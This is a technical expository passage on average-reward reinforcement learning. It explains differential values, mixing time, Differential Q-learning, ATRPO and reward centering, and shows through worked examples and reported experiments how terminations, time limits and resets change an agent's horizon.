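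The discounted and episodic values approach 100 as $p$ falls, since that is the most a difference of 1 per step can add up to under either. The differential value has no such limit and no built-in cutoff in time. The first 100 steps contribute 90.7 of the 500, and about 1,150 steps account for 90% of it.

This example also shows that how close a discount factor must be to 1 depends on the problem. On the loop, with a discount factor of 0.99, the gain and the differential value reproduced the discounted values almost exactly. For the machine with $p = 0.001$, the gain contributes $0.5/0.01 = 50$ and the differential values are 250 and −250, so the two terms add up to 300 and −200. The correct discounted values are 91.7 and 8.3. The remainder, which was about a hundredth on the loop, is more than 200 here. To bring the discounted advantage within 1% of 500, $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.99998.

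As $p$ approaches 0, the differential advantage grows without bound. At $p = 0$ the machine never switches, so a running machine has a gain of 1 and a stopped one has a gain of 0. Both have a differential value of 0, because the reward on every step equals the average, so they differ only in gain. A consequence that fades, however slowly, therefore affects the differential value, while a permanent change in the reward per step affects the gain. The discounted advantage changes smoothly as $p$ reaches 0, rising from 98.1 at $p = 0.0001$ to 100 at $p = 0$.

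### Mixing time and the reach of a value

A discounted value gives almost no weight to a reward at step 10,000, while a differential value gives it full weight. But by then the two copies of the machine have practically the same chance of running, so their expected rewards cancel. The differential value therefore reaches only as far ahead as the starting state still affects expected rewards.

*Mixing time* measures how long that takes. *MINT* (2026), a paper on multi-step temporal-difference learning, gives a standard definition: the number of steps after which, from any starting state, the probability of being in any given set of states is within 1/4 of its long-run value. The mixing time is 347 steps for the machine with $p = 0.001$ and 1 step for the machine with $p = 0.5$. After 347 steps at $p = 0.001$, half of the initial advantage has faded and the running copy has collected about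 half of its 500.

Mixing time limits how much values can differ between states. Zurek and Chen use the *span* of an optimal policy's differential values, which is the highest value minus the lowest. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the span is at most eight times the longest mixing time of any policy. It is also at most the environment's *diameter*, the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the best route. For the machine, these limits are 2,776 and 1,000, and the span is 500.

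The span can be small even when the mixing time is infinite. A machine with $p = 1$ switches at every step, so its state always depends on where it started and it never mixes. But the head start in total reward never exceeds 1, and it averages 1/2. Periodic behaviour of this kind does not make differences in the differential value large, because the gains and losses keep cancelling. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) also notes that assuming a finite mixing time for every policy is a stronger condition than assuming a weakly communicating environment. The span is therefore often the better measure of how much it matters which state the agent is in, although it does not give the number of steps over which that difference builds up.

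The span also indicates how patient a discounted agent must be to do well by the average-reward standard. Zurek and Chen describe an approach from earlier work for finding a policy whose gain is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, which is to solve a discounted problem with $\gamma = 1 - \varepsilon/H$, where $H$ is the span. Loops of 3, 30 and 300 states that pay 2 per step on average have spans of 4, 58 and 598. Staying in A earns 1 less per step than the loop, so setting $\varepsilon = 1$ gives discount factors of 0.75, 0.983 and 0.998. These are above the thresholds at which a discounted agent starts to prefer leaving, which are 0.558, 0.958 and 0.996.

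When rewards are discounted and the effect of the starting state also fades, the reach is close to the shorter of the reaches that each would give alone. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p = 0.001$, the discount alone would allow an advantage of 100 and the machine alone 500, and together they give 83.5. In a similar theoretical result that *MINT* takes from Duan and Wainwright, the number of steps of actual reward that a temporal-difference update should include before it bootstraps scales with the smaller of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and a measure of mixing. The result applies when the data come from the policy being evaluated, and using it requires knowing how fast the environment mixes.

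The figure $1/(1-\gamma)$ is only a rough guide. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it gives 100 steps, but about 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 100. Dewanto and Gallagher give a formula for the finite horizon needed to approximate a discounted sum to any chosen accuracy. For the same $\gamma$ and rewards of at most 1, the sum can reach at most 100, and approximating it to within 1 requires a horizon of 459 steps.

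Slow mixing makes values harder to compute as well as larger. Without discounting to guarantee convergence, Roger (2026), in *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning*, explains, the rate at which updates bring the estimated differences between states closer to the truth depends on how the environment mixes. For the machine each update multiplies the error in the advantage by $1-2p$. At $p = 0.001$ it takes 347 updates to halve the error, and at $p = 0.5$ one update removes it completely. (Algorithms that learn these values from experience also have to estimate the gain.)

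Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) proved in *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* that, for a class of problems that can be made larger, for example by adding tasks or lengthening them, mixing times grow polynomially with the size of the problem. They also measured such growth for strong policies that played several Atari games. They argue that existing methods are biased towards the near future in these environments and bootstrap from outdated estimates. So a differential value may in principle account for rewards very far in the future, even though the critic's estimate of it does not.

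### The horizon of an objective and the horizon of a choice

An objective's horizon is the period whose rewards count towards the score. For the average reward, that period is unlimited. The horizon of a single choice is how long choosing one action over another changes the expected rewards. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) describes this second horizon with a *response function*, which breaks down an action's benefit by how long it takes to arrive. If the response falls to near zero within about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, discounting hardly changes how actions compare.

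Suppose the agent can pay 200 for an instant repair whenever the machine is stopped, and $p = 0.001$. For an agent that otherwise never pays for repairs, a single repair brings an immediate loss of 200 and a benefit that starts at 1 per step and fades by 0.2% each step. Under average reward the benefit adds up to 500, so the repair is worth 300 more than it costs. The benefit is only 83.5 at $\gamma = 0.99$, and 90.7 at the start of a 100-step episode, falling to 9.9 with 10 steps left, so agents trained on those objectives should refuse. Paying is the right choice in the long run, because repairing the machine every time it stops raises the gain from 0.5 to $1 - 0.001 \times 200 = 0.8$.

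If the machine switched with probability 0.5, an average-reward agent would give up at most 1 unit of reward for a repair, the same as an agent that maximized only the current step's reward. Its objective would still have an infinite horizon, but its actions would not affect expected reward for more than one step.

Part of a state's differential value can also come from rewards far in the future that the agent's actions don't affect. Suppose a schedule outside the agent's control switches it between two games with probability 0.001 per step, and the first game gives 1 more reward per step than the second. The differential value of being in the first game is then 500 higher. No move within either game changes the schedule, so this 500 is the same for every action and cancels when actions are compared. The mixing time of the whole process is 347 steps, even if the effect of each move ends within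 five. Long mixing times such as those Riemer and colleagues measured are therefore compatible with short horizons for individual choices.

How far ahead a differential value function looks also depends on the policy. If the agent repairs the machine every time it stops, the environment's switching probability stays the same, but a breakdown reduces total reward by exactly 200 and has no later effect, because the machine is running again at once. The differential advantage of a running machine therefore falls from 500 to 200, all of it from a single step, and the discounted advantage is now also 200.

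## Learning average-reward values in practice

The gain and differential values of the three-state loop can be computed from three equations, but this requires knowing every transition and reward. A learning agent has to estimate the gain and differential values from experience, and each estimate depends on the other because differential values measure rewards relative to the gain.

### Three ways to estimate the reward rate

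The simplest algorithms store a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for every combination of state and action. The entry estimates the differential value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best actions afterwards. The loop needs four entries: staying in A, leaving A, moving on from B, and moving on from C. The algorithms also use an estimate $\hat g$ of the best achievable gain, which many authors call the *reward rate*. After every step they compute the error

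$$\delta_t = r_t - \hat g + \max_a Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)$$

and add a fraction $\alpha$ of it to the entry for the action just taken. Ordinary Q-learning works the same way, except that it multiplies the next state's value by $\gamma$ and subtracts no reward rate. Average-reward algorithms differ mainly in how they obtain $\hat g$.

*R-learning*, which Schwartz introduced in 1993, stores $\hat g$ as a separate number. As Dewanto and colleagues describe it, the algorithm adds to $\hat g$ a small fraction of

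$$r_t + \max_a Q(s_{t+1},a) - \max_a Q(s_t,a) - \hat g,$$

but only when the agent has taken the action with the highest estimate. An agent also has to try other actions now and then to learn about them, and these exploratory actions, which are mostly worse, would distort the estimate. The drawback is that R-learning discards what exploratory steps could tell it about the reward rate. Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026), in *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, mention another known weakness, which is that R-learning needs one step size for the table and another for the rate.

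*Relative value iteration Q-learning*, or RVI Q-learning, computes its estimate of the gain, $\hat g$, from the table of values instead of storing it separately. In the simplest version, $\hat g$ is the entry for one fixed state-action pair. This works because differential values remain valid when the same constant is added to all of them, so the whole table can shift until that entry equals the gain.

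Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, introduced *Differential Q-learning*. It stores $\hat g$ separately, like R-learning, but updates it after every action, using the same error as for the table:

$$\hat g \leftarrow \hat g + \eta\,\alpha\,\delta_t,$$

where $\eta$ is a positive constant. If outcomes keep turning out better than the table predicts, the estimated reward rate rises.

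Suppose an agent on the loop starts in C, with all entries and $\hat g$ at zero and $\alpha = \eta = 0.5$. It moves to A and then stays there for one step.

| Step | Reward | Error $\delta$ | Table entry | $\hat g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to A | 6 | 6 − 0 + 0 − 0 = 6 | C: 0 → 3 | 0 → 1.5 |
| Stay in A | 1 | 1 − 1.5 + 0 − 0 = −0.5 | Stay: 0 → −0.25 | 1.5 → 1.375 |

Staying earned a positive reward, but its value estimate fell to −0.25 because the reward was below the estimated reward rate. Leaving now has the higher estimate, 0, although the agent has never tried it. Ordinary Q-learning would have raised the estimate for staying to 0.5 on the same experience, and a greedy agent would have stayed again.

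With suitable step sizes, $\hat g$ converges to 2 and the entries converge to −1.25 for staying, −0.25 for leaving, 1.75 for B and 3.75 for C. The last three are the differential values −2, 0 and 2 shifted up by 1.75. The entry for staying is 1 lower than the entry for leaving, which is the reward lost by staying once. The starting values and $\eta$ determine the shift. Wan and colleagues also give a version that estimates the shift and removes it.

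For the same two steps, RVI Q-learning with C as its reference would set $\hat g$ to 3 after the first step and lower the entry for staying to −1 after the second. If the reference were instead the action of staying in A, $\hat g$ would change only when the agent stayed there, which would become rare once it had learned to leave.

Wan and colleagues found this problem in a queuing task, where an agent accepts or rejects arriving customers of four priorities for ten servers. They ran both algorithms 30 times for 80,000 steps at many settings, and tried all 88 state-action pairs as the reference for RVI Q-learning. Typical runs of either algorithm rose from a reward rate of about 2.2 to about 2.6, close to the optimum of nearly 2.7. Differential Q-learning did well over a wide range of settings. RVI Q-learning did well with a good reference but poorly with one that rarely occurs, such as a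 pair in which all ten servers are free. Choosing a good reference requires knowing which situations are common under the best policy, which is a large part of what the algorithm is supposed to learn.

### What convergence requires

Wan and colleagues proved that Differential Q-learning finds the best gain under five conditions:

- The agent can get from every state to every other, which rules out trapdoors.
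- The Bellman equation determines the values up to a constant.
- The step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The most frequently updated entry receives at most a bounded multiple of the updates that the least frequently updated one receives.

The proof relies on the fact that the reward-rate estimate $\hat g$ and the table change by amounts proportional to the same error. In the worked example, $\hat g$ therefore always equals half the sum of the table's entries, so it is 1.5 when they add up to 3 and 1.375 when they add up to 2.75. Differential Q-learning is thus equivalent to a form of RVI Q-learning that uses the whole table as its reference.

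A proof that an algorithm converges doesn't show how long it takes. Speed is harder to analyse without a discount factor, because a single update need not bring two sets of estimates closer together. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (Saha, Deb and colleagues, 2026) cites results from 2025 and 2026 that bound the error after a finite number of updates for ordinary actions. It extends such bounds to *options*, which are actions that last for several steps, such as "walk to the next hallway". It shows that several consecutive updates shrink the gap between two sets of estimates by a fixed factor below 1, even where one update does not. The mean squared error then falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$ after $k$ updates, so making the typical error ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many updates.

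Their bound also contains the factor $1/(1-c)^3$, which becomes very large when the environment mixes slowly. For the machine that switches between running and stopped with probability $p$, one update multiplies the differences by $c = 1-2p$, so the factor is 125 at $p = 0.1$ and 125 million at $p = 0.001$. This is an upper limit, so real errors may be much smaller. The assumptions are also restrictive. The environment must sometimes remain in the same state for a step, which B and C on the loop never do, and the algorithm must update every entry at once. A simulator that can start from any state makes such updates possible, but an agent in one endless run can only update the entry for what it has just done.

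Shtossel and colleagues also study actions of varying length, but focus on estimating the reward rate when rewards and durations change over time. They use a modified harmonic mean of the rates that individual actions earned, and report improvements over existing algorithms on a two-state problem and on Bitcoin trading with real data. However, a harmonic mean equals total reward divided by total time only in special cases. If one action earns 10 in an hour and another earns 40 in two hours, the agent has earned 50 in three hours, or 16.7 an hour, while the harmonic mean of the two rates, 10 and 20 an hour, is 13.3.

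### Average-reward training with neural networks

These guarantees apply only to tabular methods, and Wan and colleagues call this the most important limitation of their work. Large problems need neural networks. Most deep reinforcement learning algorithms use discounting, so researchers have usually built average-reward versions by modifying discounted algorithms.

*On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (Zhang and Ross, 2021) modifies trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update may change the policy. TRPO's limit comes from a theorem that guarantees an improvement in discounted value, minus a penalty for changing the policy. The penalty grows so quickly as $\gamma$ approaches 1 that the guarantee becomes meaningless for the average reward.

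Zhang and Ross derived a new guarantee in which the penalty depends on *Kemeny's constant*, the expected number of steps to reach a target state drawn at random in proportion to how often the agent visits it. For the machine, the constant is $1 + 1/(2p)$, which gives 2 steps at $p = 0.5$ and 501 at $p = 0.001$. When the constant is large, a small change in the policy can greatly change where the agent spends its time, so safe updates have to be smaller. Computing the constant is impractical in large problems, so the developer sets the limit on update size by hand.

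In each iteration, average-reward TRPO (ATRPO) runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps and computes the mean reward. It then trains the critic to predict each reward minus this mean, plus the critic's own estimate for the next state. The difference between this target and the critic's current estimate measures how much better than expected the action was, and ATRPO uses it to update the policy in the same way as TRPO.

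Zhang and Ross compared the two algorithms on three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, whose task is to run as fast as possible without falling. They trained each policy for 10 million steps, with ten random seeds per setting. When a robot fell during training, it received a penalty of 100 and was moved to a random starting state, and the run continued. To evaluate the policies, they added up undiscounted rewards until the robot fell or reached 1,000 steps, then repeated this with a limit of 10,000 steps.

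TRPO with its best discount factor matched ATRPO on HalfCheetah, the easiest task, but ATRPO did much better on Ant and Humanoid. On Humanoid, ATRPO scored 50.1% higher over 1,000 steps and 913% higher over 10,000. All ten ATRPO runs completed the 10,000 steps, whereas the median TRPO run fell after about 450. TRPO's best discount factor was 0.99 on HalfCheetah and Ant but 0.95 on Humanoid, and raising it did not necessarily help.

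The 913% figure mostly reflects survival, because a robot that stays upright keeps earning rewards. It isn't evidence that ATRPO's critic predicted rewards thousands of steps ahead. A robot can run for 10,000 steps by repeatedly recovering its balance within a second or two. Training for long-run performance may therefore produce a policy that keeps the robot upright for a long time, even if each choice depends only on the near future.

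TRPO and ATRPO learn from data that the current policy has just produced. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is *off-policy*, so it can also reuse experience from earlier policies. It rewards the agent for keeping its behaviour varied and updates the policy so that each action's probability grows exponentially with the critic's estimate for it. In the discounted setting, this update is proven to raise the value of every state-action pair. The proof does not carry over directly to the average-reward setting, because differential values only compare states under one policy and do not show which of two policies is better overall.

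*Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) proved that the same form of update, applied to differential values, raises the reward rate, counting the extra reward for variety. The earlier *RVI-SAC* (2024) proved a similar theorem and used RVI Q-learning for the critic. An off-policy algorithm still needs the reward rate of its current policy, but averaging old rewards gives the rate of the policies that produced them.

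### Two temporal-difference errors

Differential Q-learning avoids averaging old rewards by using the temporal-difference error to update its estimate of the reward rate. This has often been unstable with neural networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) offers an explanation that distinguishes two quantities, both called the temporal-difference error. The *explicit* error is the usual one, the target minus the current prediction. The *implicit* error is how much the update actually changes the prediction, divided by the step size.

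In a table, the explicit and implicit errors are always equal, because adding $\alpha\delta$ to an entry changes it by exactly $\alpha\delta$. If the estimate is instead a weighted sum of state-action features, the update changes each weight in proportion to its feature, so the prediction changes by $\alpha\delta$ times the squared length of the feature vector. With a squared length of 4, an explicit error of 0.5 becomes an implicit error of 2. Updating on batches widens the gap further, because learning from one example also changes the predictions for the others. In a deep network, no simple formula connects the two errors.

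The convergence proof for Differential Q-learning requires the reward-rate estimate $\hat g$ to follow actual changes in the value estimates. In a network, the explicit error no longer measures those changes, which introduces a mistake in $\hat g$. This mistake enters the next error, which then changes $\hat g$ again, so the mistakes can accumulate.

Rojas and Lee measured the gap on a pendulum task and on the Atari game Breakout, and found it was larger for more complex networks and shrank as learning stabilized. They then trained a deep version of Differential Q-learning on Breakout from three initial guesses of the reward rate, with four runs each. With the explicit error, the estimated rate could diverge and scores were much lower than with the implicit error, which kept the rate more stable. In a separate comparison with step sizes tuned for each method, the implicit error also gave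 better results early in training than a previous fix that uses the smallest error in each batch.

Rojas and Lee caution that instability may have other causes. They tested average-reward learning on one game, which has an end, and measured scores per episode. So the experiment supports their account of why the rate estimate diverges, but it doesn't show how well the corrected algorithm would do in a continuing task.

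### Removing the constant from discounted values

The reward rate is also useful to algorithms that keep a discount factor. In *Reward Centering*, Naik and colleagues use it to remove the constant $g/(1-\gamma)$ from discounted values, by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward before learning:

$$\delta_t = r_t - \hat g + \gamma\, V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

If $\hat g$ is accurate, the modified rewards average zero and the constant disappears. If it is off by $k$, every value shifts by $k/(1-\gamma)$. A running average of past rewards is accurate enough when the agent learns about the policy it is following. In an off-policy test with seven states, however, the policy being learned about earned 0.25 per step, while the policy generating the data earned about 0.5. The running average settled near 0.5, which shifts every value by about 25 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Updating $\hat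 g$ with the temporal-difference error fixes this, as in Differential Q-learning, which is the same method with $\gamma = 1$.

Naik and colleagues ran Q-learning with and without centering on the queuing task. They recorded the highest action value in each state near the end of training:

| Discount factor | Constant, $2.6/(1-\gamma)$ | Learned value, no centering | Learned value, centering |
|---|---|---|---|
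| 0.5 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 26 | 26.6 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 260 | 268 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 2,600 | 1,434 | 0.51 |

The constant in the table assumes a reward rate of about 2.6, which is typical for this task. By the end of training, the uncentered algorithm had roughly reached this constant at $\gamma = 0.99$ but was probably only a little over halfway to it at $\gamma = 0.999$. Its performance worsened as $\gamma$ approached 1, while the centered version's did not worsen and, for many settings, kept improving up to $\gamma = 1$.

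Adding the same number to every reward should not matter in a continuing task, because it changes all policies' averages equally. But when Naik and colleagues added constants between −8 and 8, the behavior of ordinary Q-learning varied greatly with the constant. This is probably because untried actions keep their initial estimate of 0, which is low compared with values near 260 and high compared with values of −500. Centering removed the effect. In three further tasks, with neural networks or simpler approximations, centering again prevented either the decline at high discount factors or the sensitivity to added constants. Wan and colleagues later found that centering raised the reward rate by an average of 10.76% across their simulated robot tasks.

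Centering can change the goal of an episodic task. If a robot in a maze gets −1 per step until it finds the exit, the best policy is to leave quickly. Subtracting the average of −1 makes every reward zero, so all policies become equally good.

Naik and colleagues suggest that centering could also let an agent change its discount factor while it learns. The agent might start with a low discount factor, when its estimates are poor, and raise it as the environment becomes more predictable. Without centering, raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 would multiply the constant part of each state's value by ten, and the agent would have to relearn it in every state.

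### Why discounting persists and what limits the learned horizon

Zhang and Ross note that researchers commonly train policies for simulated robots with discounting but always evaluate them without it. Researchers still use discounting partly because it works well enough on tasks such as HalfCheetah, and partly because the alternative needs a reliable estimate of the reward rate, which has been hard to get with neural networks. A discount factor very close to 1 is a possible compromise, but it makes learning less stable and can also worsen generalization from limited data. TRPO did best on Humanoid with a discount factor of 0.95, which corresponds to looking about 20 steps ahead.

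Dropping the discount factor does not guarantee a long horizon either, because the estimate of the reward rate can limit it. Suppose the machine switches with probability 0.0001, so it runs for 10,000 steps at a time on average, and $\hat g$ is a running average that moves 1% of the way towards each new reward. When the machine starts running, $\hat g$ is near 0, but it climbs to nearly 1 within a few hundred steps, after which running no longer looks better than average. The rewards exceed $\hat g$ by a total of about 100 over the stretch, so the learner values a running machine at about 100 more than a stopped one, when the true difference is 5,000. A discount factor of 0.99 would give almost the same figure. The theory avoids this problem by shrinking the step size towards zero, but a smaller step size also makes the estimate slower to adjust when the policy or the environment changes.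 ATRPO has a similar limitation if the batch it uses to compute the mean reward is short compared with the slowest changes in the environment.

Errors in the critic also accumulate over a long horizon. Suppose a warning light on the machine switches on or off with probability 0.001 per step and has no connection with reward, but the critic's training targets are 0.01 too high whenever it is on. The differential value of having the light on is then 5 too high, because the error repeats for as long as the light's state persists. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the error would be about 0.8. An undiscounted learner can therefore overvalue a long-lasting but irrelevant feature by several steps' worth of reward.

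No algorithm can learn from consequences the agent never experiences. On the loop with 30 states and a reward of 60 at the end, going round earns an average of 2 a step and staying in A earns 1. Suppose the agent could also turn back to A from every other state. If it chose at random between going on and turning back, it would complete only about one in 540 million trips, since it would have to go on 29 times in a row. It would almost certainly settle on staying in A long before it saw the reward. The average-reward objective gives that reward full weight, and the convergence theorem covers this case because it assumes the agent tries everything infinitely often. In a table, the entries for the later states would stay at their initial values. A neural network would fill them in by generalizing from states the agent has visited, and no experience would correct those estimates if they were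 wrong.

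## What terminations, time limits and resets do to the horizon

Agents usually gather experience in short pieces. A simulated robot, for example, typically runs for at most 1,000 steps before the software stops it and returns it to a starting position. The learning algorithm still has to assign a value to what would have followed, and how it does this largely determines whether its estimates include rewards beyond the stopping point.

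### What value follows a cut

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard software interface for training environments that reports terminations and truncations separately, which its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly do. A termination is triggered by the state, as when a robot falls, while a truncation is triggered by a time limit. If a car race terminates after the last lap, the agent can cross the finish line on a path that would lead to a crash a second later, because the episode ends before the crash. If the race is only truncated there, the agent should drive as though it had to keep racing, which is slower but safer.

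A reset is a separate event. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, point out that a simulator can reset a robot several times within one episode, and that resets can also occur in a continuing task. The value that a temporal-difference update uses for later rewards depends on how the learner treats the event:

| Event | Value used for later rewards |
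|---|---|
| Termination | 0 |
| Time limit that belongs to the task | 0, with the time left included in the state |
| Truncation | Estimate for the last state before the cut |
| Edge of a training batch | Estimate for the last state in the batch |
| Reset treated as an ordinary step | Estimate for the state after the reset |

Algorithms such as PPO collect a fixed number of steps and then update the policy. Reaching the edge of this batch doesn't end anything in the environment, so *rl-triton* (2026), which describes fast code for these calculations, handles the edge separately from terminations and truncations.

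A learner can easily bootstrap from the wrong state, because many environments reset themselves automatically and the next observation it receives already belongs to a new episode. *Jaxnasium* (2026), an environment library, stores the final observation of the old episode so that the learner can still bootstrap from it. In the three-state loop with a discount factor of 0.99, if a cut comes in C and the reset puts the agent in A, the learner should use the value of C, which is 202.01, but could mistakenly use the value of A, which is 197.99.

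### Training on pieces of two steps

Suppose a designer splits training on the three-state loop into two-step episodes, each starting from a random state. An agent that leaves A receives the reward of 6 on the third step, so no episode contains both the departure and the reward.

A learner that knows the time left and sets the value at the cut to zero will stay in A, because staying earns 2 over a full piece and leaving earns 0.

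A learner that bootstraps at the cut with $\gamma = 0.99$ will leave A. Pieces that start in C include the reward of 6, which raises the estimate for C. Steps from B to C then raise the estimate for B, and steps from A to B raise the estimate for leaving A. After enough pieces, the learner values leaving at about 197.99 and staying once before leaving at about 197.01. Its horizon is on the order of 100 steps, although no piece lasted more than two.

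The random starting states are essential. If every piece started in A, the agent would reach C only at the cut and would never receive the 6, so the estimate for C would keep its initial value.

A common mistake is to treat the value after the cut as zero without including the remaining time in the learner's input. Each estimate then averages over steps that end a piece and steps that don't, in proportions that depend on the agent's behaviour. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and the agent almost always leaves A. Half its steps from each state are the last in their piece, and the estimates are 2 for staying and 1.75 for leaving, so the agent switches to staying. Now two thirds of its steps from A are last steps, while B occurs almost only at the start of a piece. The estimates become 1.8 for staying and 2.4 for leaving, so the agent switches back, and learning may not settle on either choice.

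### Time limits inside and outside the task

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed these cases and gave a remedy for each. If the agent really has only a fixed period in which to perform, the time limit is part of the environment. The learner should put zero at the limit and receive the remaining time as an input, because two otherwise identical states have different values when different amounts of time remain. If the task has no such limit and the designer adds one only to vary the agent's experience, the learner should bootstrap. The target for the value of the current state is then

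$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a termination,}\\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit.}\end{cases}$$

They call this *partial-episode bootstrapping*.

One of their examples shows why the remaining time matters. An agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump, which earns 1, but after jumping it loses 1 on every later step. Over a fixed period, the best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent that cannot tell how much time is left cannot learn this policy, and if the period is longer than one step, the best it can do is never jump.

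In a small grid world, the agent could earn 50 at one corner or 20 at the opposite one, each move cost 1, and episodes lasted three steps. The three treatments of the time limit led to different behaviour:

- The learner that knew the time left went to the nearest goal if it could get there and otherwise stayed where it was.
- The learner that put zero at the limit without knowing the time always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not arrive in time.
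- The learner that bootstrapped always headed for the corner worth 50, however far away it was.

The same contrast appeared on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot trained with PPO. An agent informed of its 300-step time limit learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain a little distance. An agent that trained on 200-step pieces, but bootstrapped at the end of each piece, learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. As with ATRPO's robots, surviving this long does not require a far-sighted critic, and Pardo and colleagues report a discount factor of only 0.99 here.

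Wrong values at time limits also make old experience misleading, because the chance that a time limit follows a given state changes with the policy. In another grid world, Q-learning learned much more slowly when it reused a large store of past experience. Bootstrapping at the time limit almost eliminated this slowdown.

Later work treats the distinction between termination and truncation as basic. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that bootstrapping at time limits helped most on Ant and HalfCheetah, where robots reach the limit more often. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this bootstrapping standard practice for off-policy algorithms, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) ranks the distinction as the most consequential implementation detail. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*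 (2026) instead proposes running each episode past its nominal end and using the actual rewards, until the remaining discounted rewards are negligible.

### When a reset shortens the horizon

A reset need not affect the objective. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, returned agents to the start at random moments during training, without updating any value for the jump. In a grid world, moderate reset rates made Q-learning faster, partly because they cut off long detours, so that information about the goal travelled back to the start in fewer episodes. Very frequent resets stopped the agent from reaching the goal. On a second task, with a cliff and occasional gusts of wind, resets sped up learning without changing the policy it arrived at. Changing the discount factor hardly affected the speed of learning,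 but a lower value led to a longer route further from the cliff.

The result is different if the learner treats the reset as an ordinary step. Consider the machine that switches between running and stopped with probability $p = 0.001$, and suppose that a reset starts it running with probability $\varepsilon$ after each step. A reset puts two copies of the machine in the same state, so any head start ends there. The differential advantage of a running machine becomes

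$$\frac{1}{1-(1-\varepsilon)(1-2p)}.$$

This is the formula for the discounted advantage with $1-\varepsilon$ in place of $\gamma$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the advantage falls from 500 to 83.5, even though the learner uses no discounting. If the learner skips the reset and bootstraps from the state before it, the advantage is 500 again.

### Deep learning without resets

These calculations assume that the learner finds the correct values. Wan and colleagues at Meta tested how well common deep learning algorithms do this in continuing tasks. They used PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC), DQN (Q-learning with a neural network), and two other off-policy actor-critic methods, DDPG and TD3. The tasks were 15 simulated robot tasks and six Atari games. Five of the robot tasks had no resets, five had predefined resets, and five had resets that the agent controlled. The Atari games all had predefined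 resets. DQN was tested only on the Atari games, and DDPG and TD3 only on the robot tasks. Each algorithm had ten runs per task, and each run lasted 3 million steps for the robot tasks and 5 million for Atari.

In the five tasks without resets, the agent could in principle recover from any position. The Ant robot's legs had a wider range of motion than usual so that it could turn itself over. But none of the algorithms learned a reasonable policy in most runs on Swimmer, HumanoidStandup or this modified Ant.

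To check whether the lack of resets was responsible, Wan and colleagues added random resets with a probability of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 per step. They measured how far each policy's reward rate exceeded that of random actions and compared the best of the three reset versions with the original task. The percentage increases in this margin were:

| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
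| Swimmer | 370 | 465 | 1,384 | 9 |
| HumanoidStandup | 35 | 47 | 201 | 13 |
| Modified Ant | 37 | 46 | 150 | 34 |
| Reacher | – | 0.6 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Pusher | 2.0 | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

DDPG did worse than random actions on Reacher without resets, so a percentage would not be meaningful there. Taking the best of three reset rates favours resets somewhat, but it can hardly explain a margin nearly 15 times as large, as for SAC on Swimmer.

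Wan and colleagues identified two causes. In HumanoidStandup, where a robot starts on its back and has to stand up, the DDPG agent spent long periods in a small set of poor positions because it explored too little to escape them. Random resets moved it out.

In Swimmer, a snake-like robot kept turning in one direction. The angle of its front segment drifted from 0 to about −50 radians, or roughly eight full turns, in the first million steps. A full turn makes no physical difference, but the network received the angle as a number, so its input kept reaching new values. Converting every angle to its equivalent between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ raised the margin over random actions by 1,608% for DDPG, 347% for TD3 and 1,027% for SAC, without any resets.

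Both causes concern exploration and generalization. Resets helped by keeping the agent in states where its estimates were useful, so the poor results are not evidence that the objective was too far-sighted.

### Counting the rewards after a fall

In the five robot tasks with predefined resets, a robot that fell or flipped over received a penalty of 10 and started again. Wan and colleagues compared agents that counted rewards after the reset with agents trained on the episodic version, which counted no rewards after a fall. They evaluated both for 10,000 steps with resets.

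In most cases, the agents that counted later rewards earned more per step and fell more often. On Humanoid with SAC, they averaged 8.01 per step with about 164 resets, while the episodic agents averaged 6.16 with 1.4 resets. Exceptions included PPO on Walker2d, where the episodic agents earned 5.14 per step against 4.52. The Atari games showed the same general pattern.

A fall loses less value here when the agent's horizon extends past the reset. If a robot earns about 6 per step, an episodic critic with $\gamma = 0.99$ values staying upright at about 600, and a fall loses all of it. An agent that counts the rewards after the reset loses only the penalty of 10 and the difference in value between running and standing at the start.

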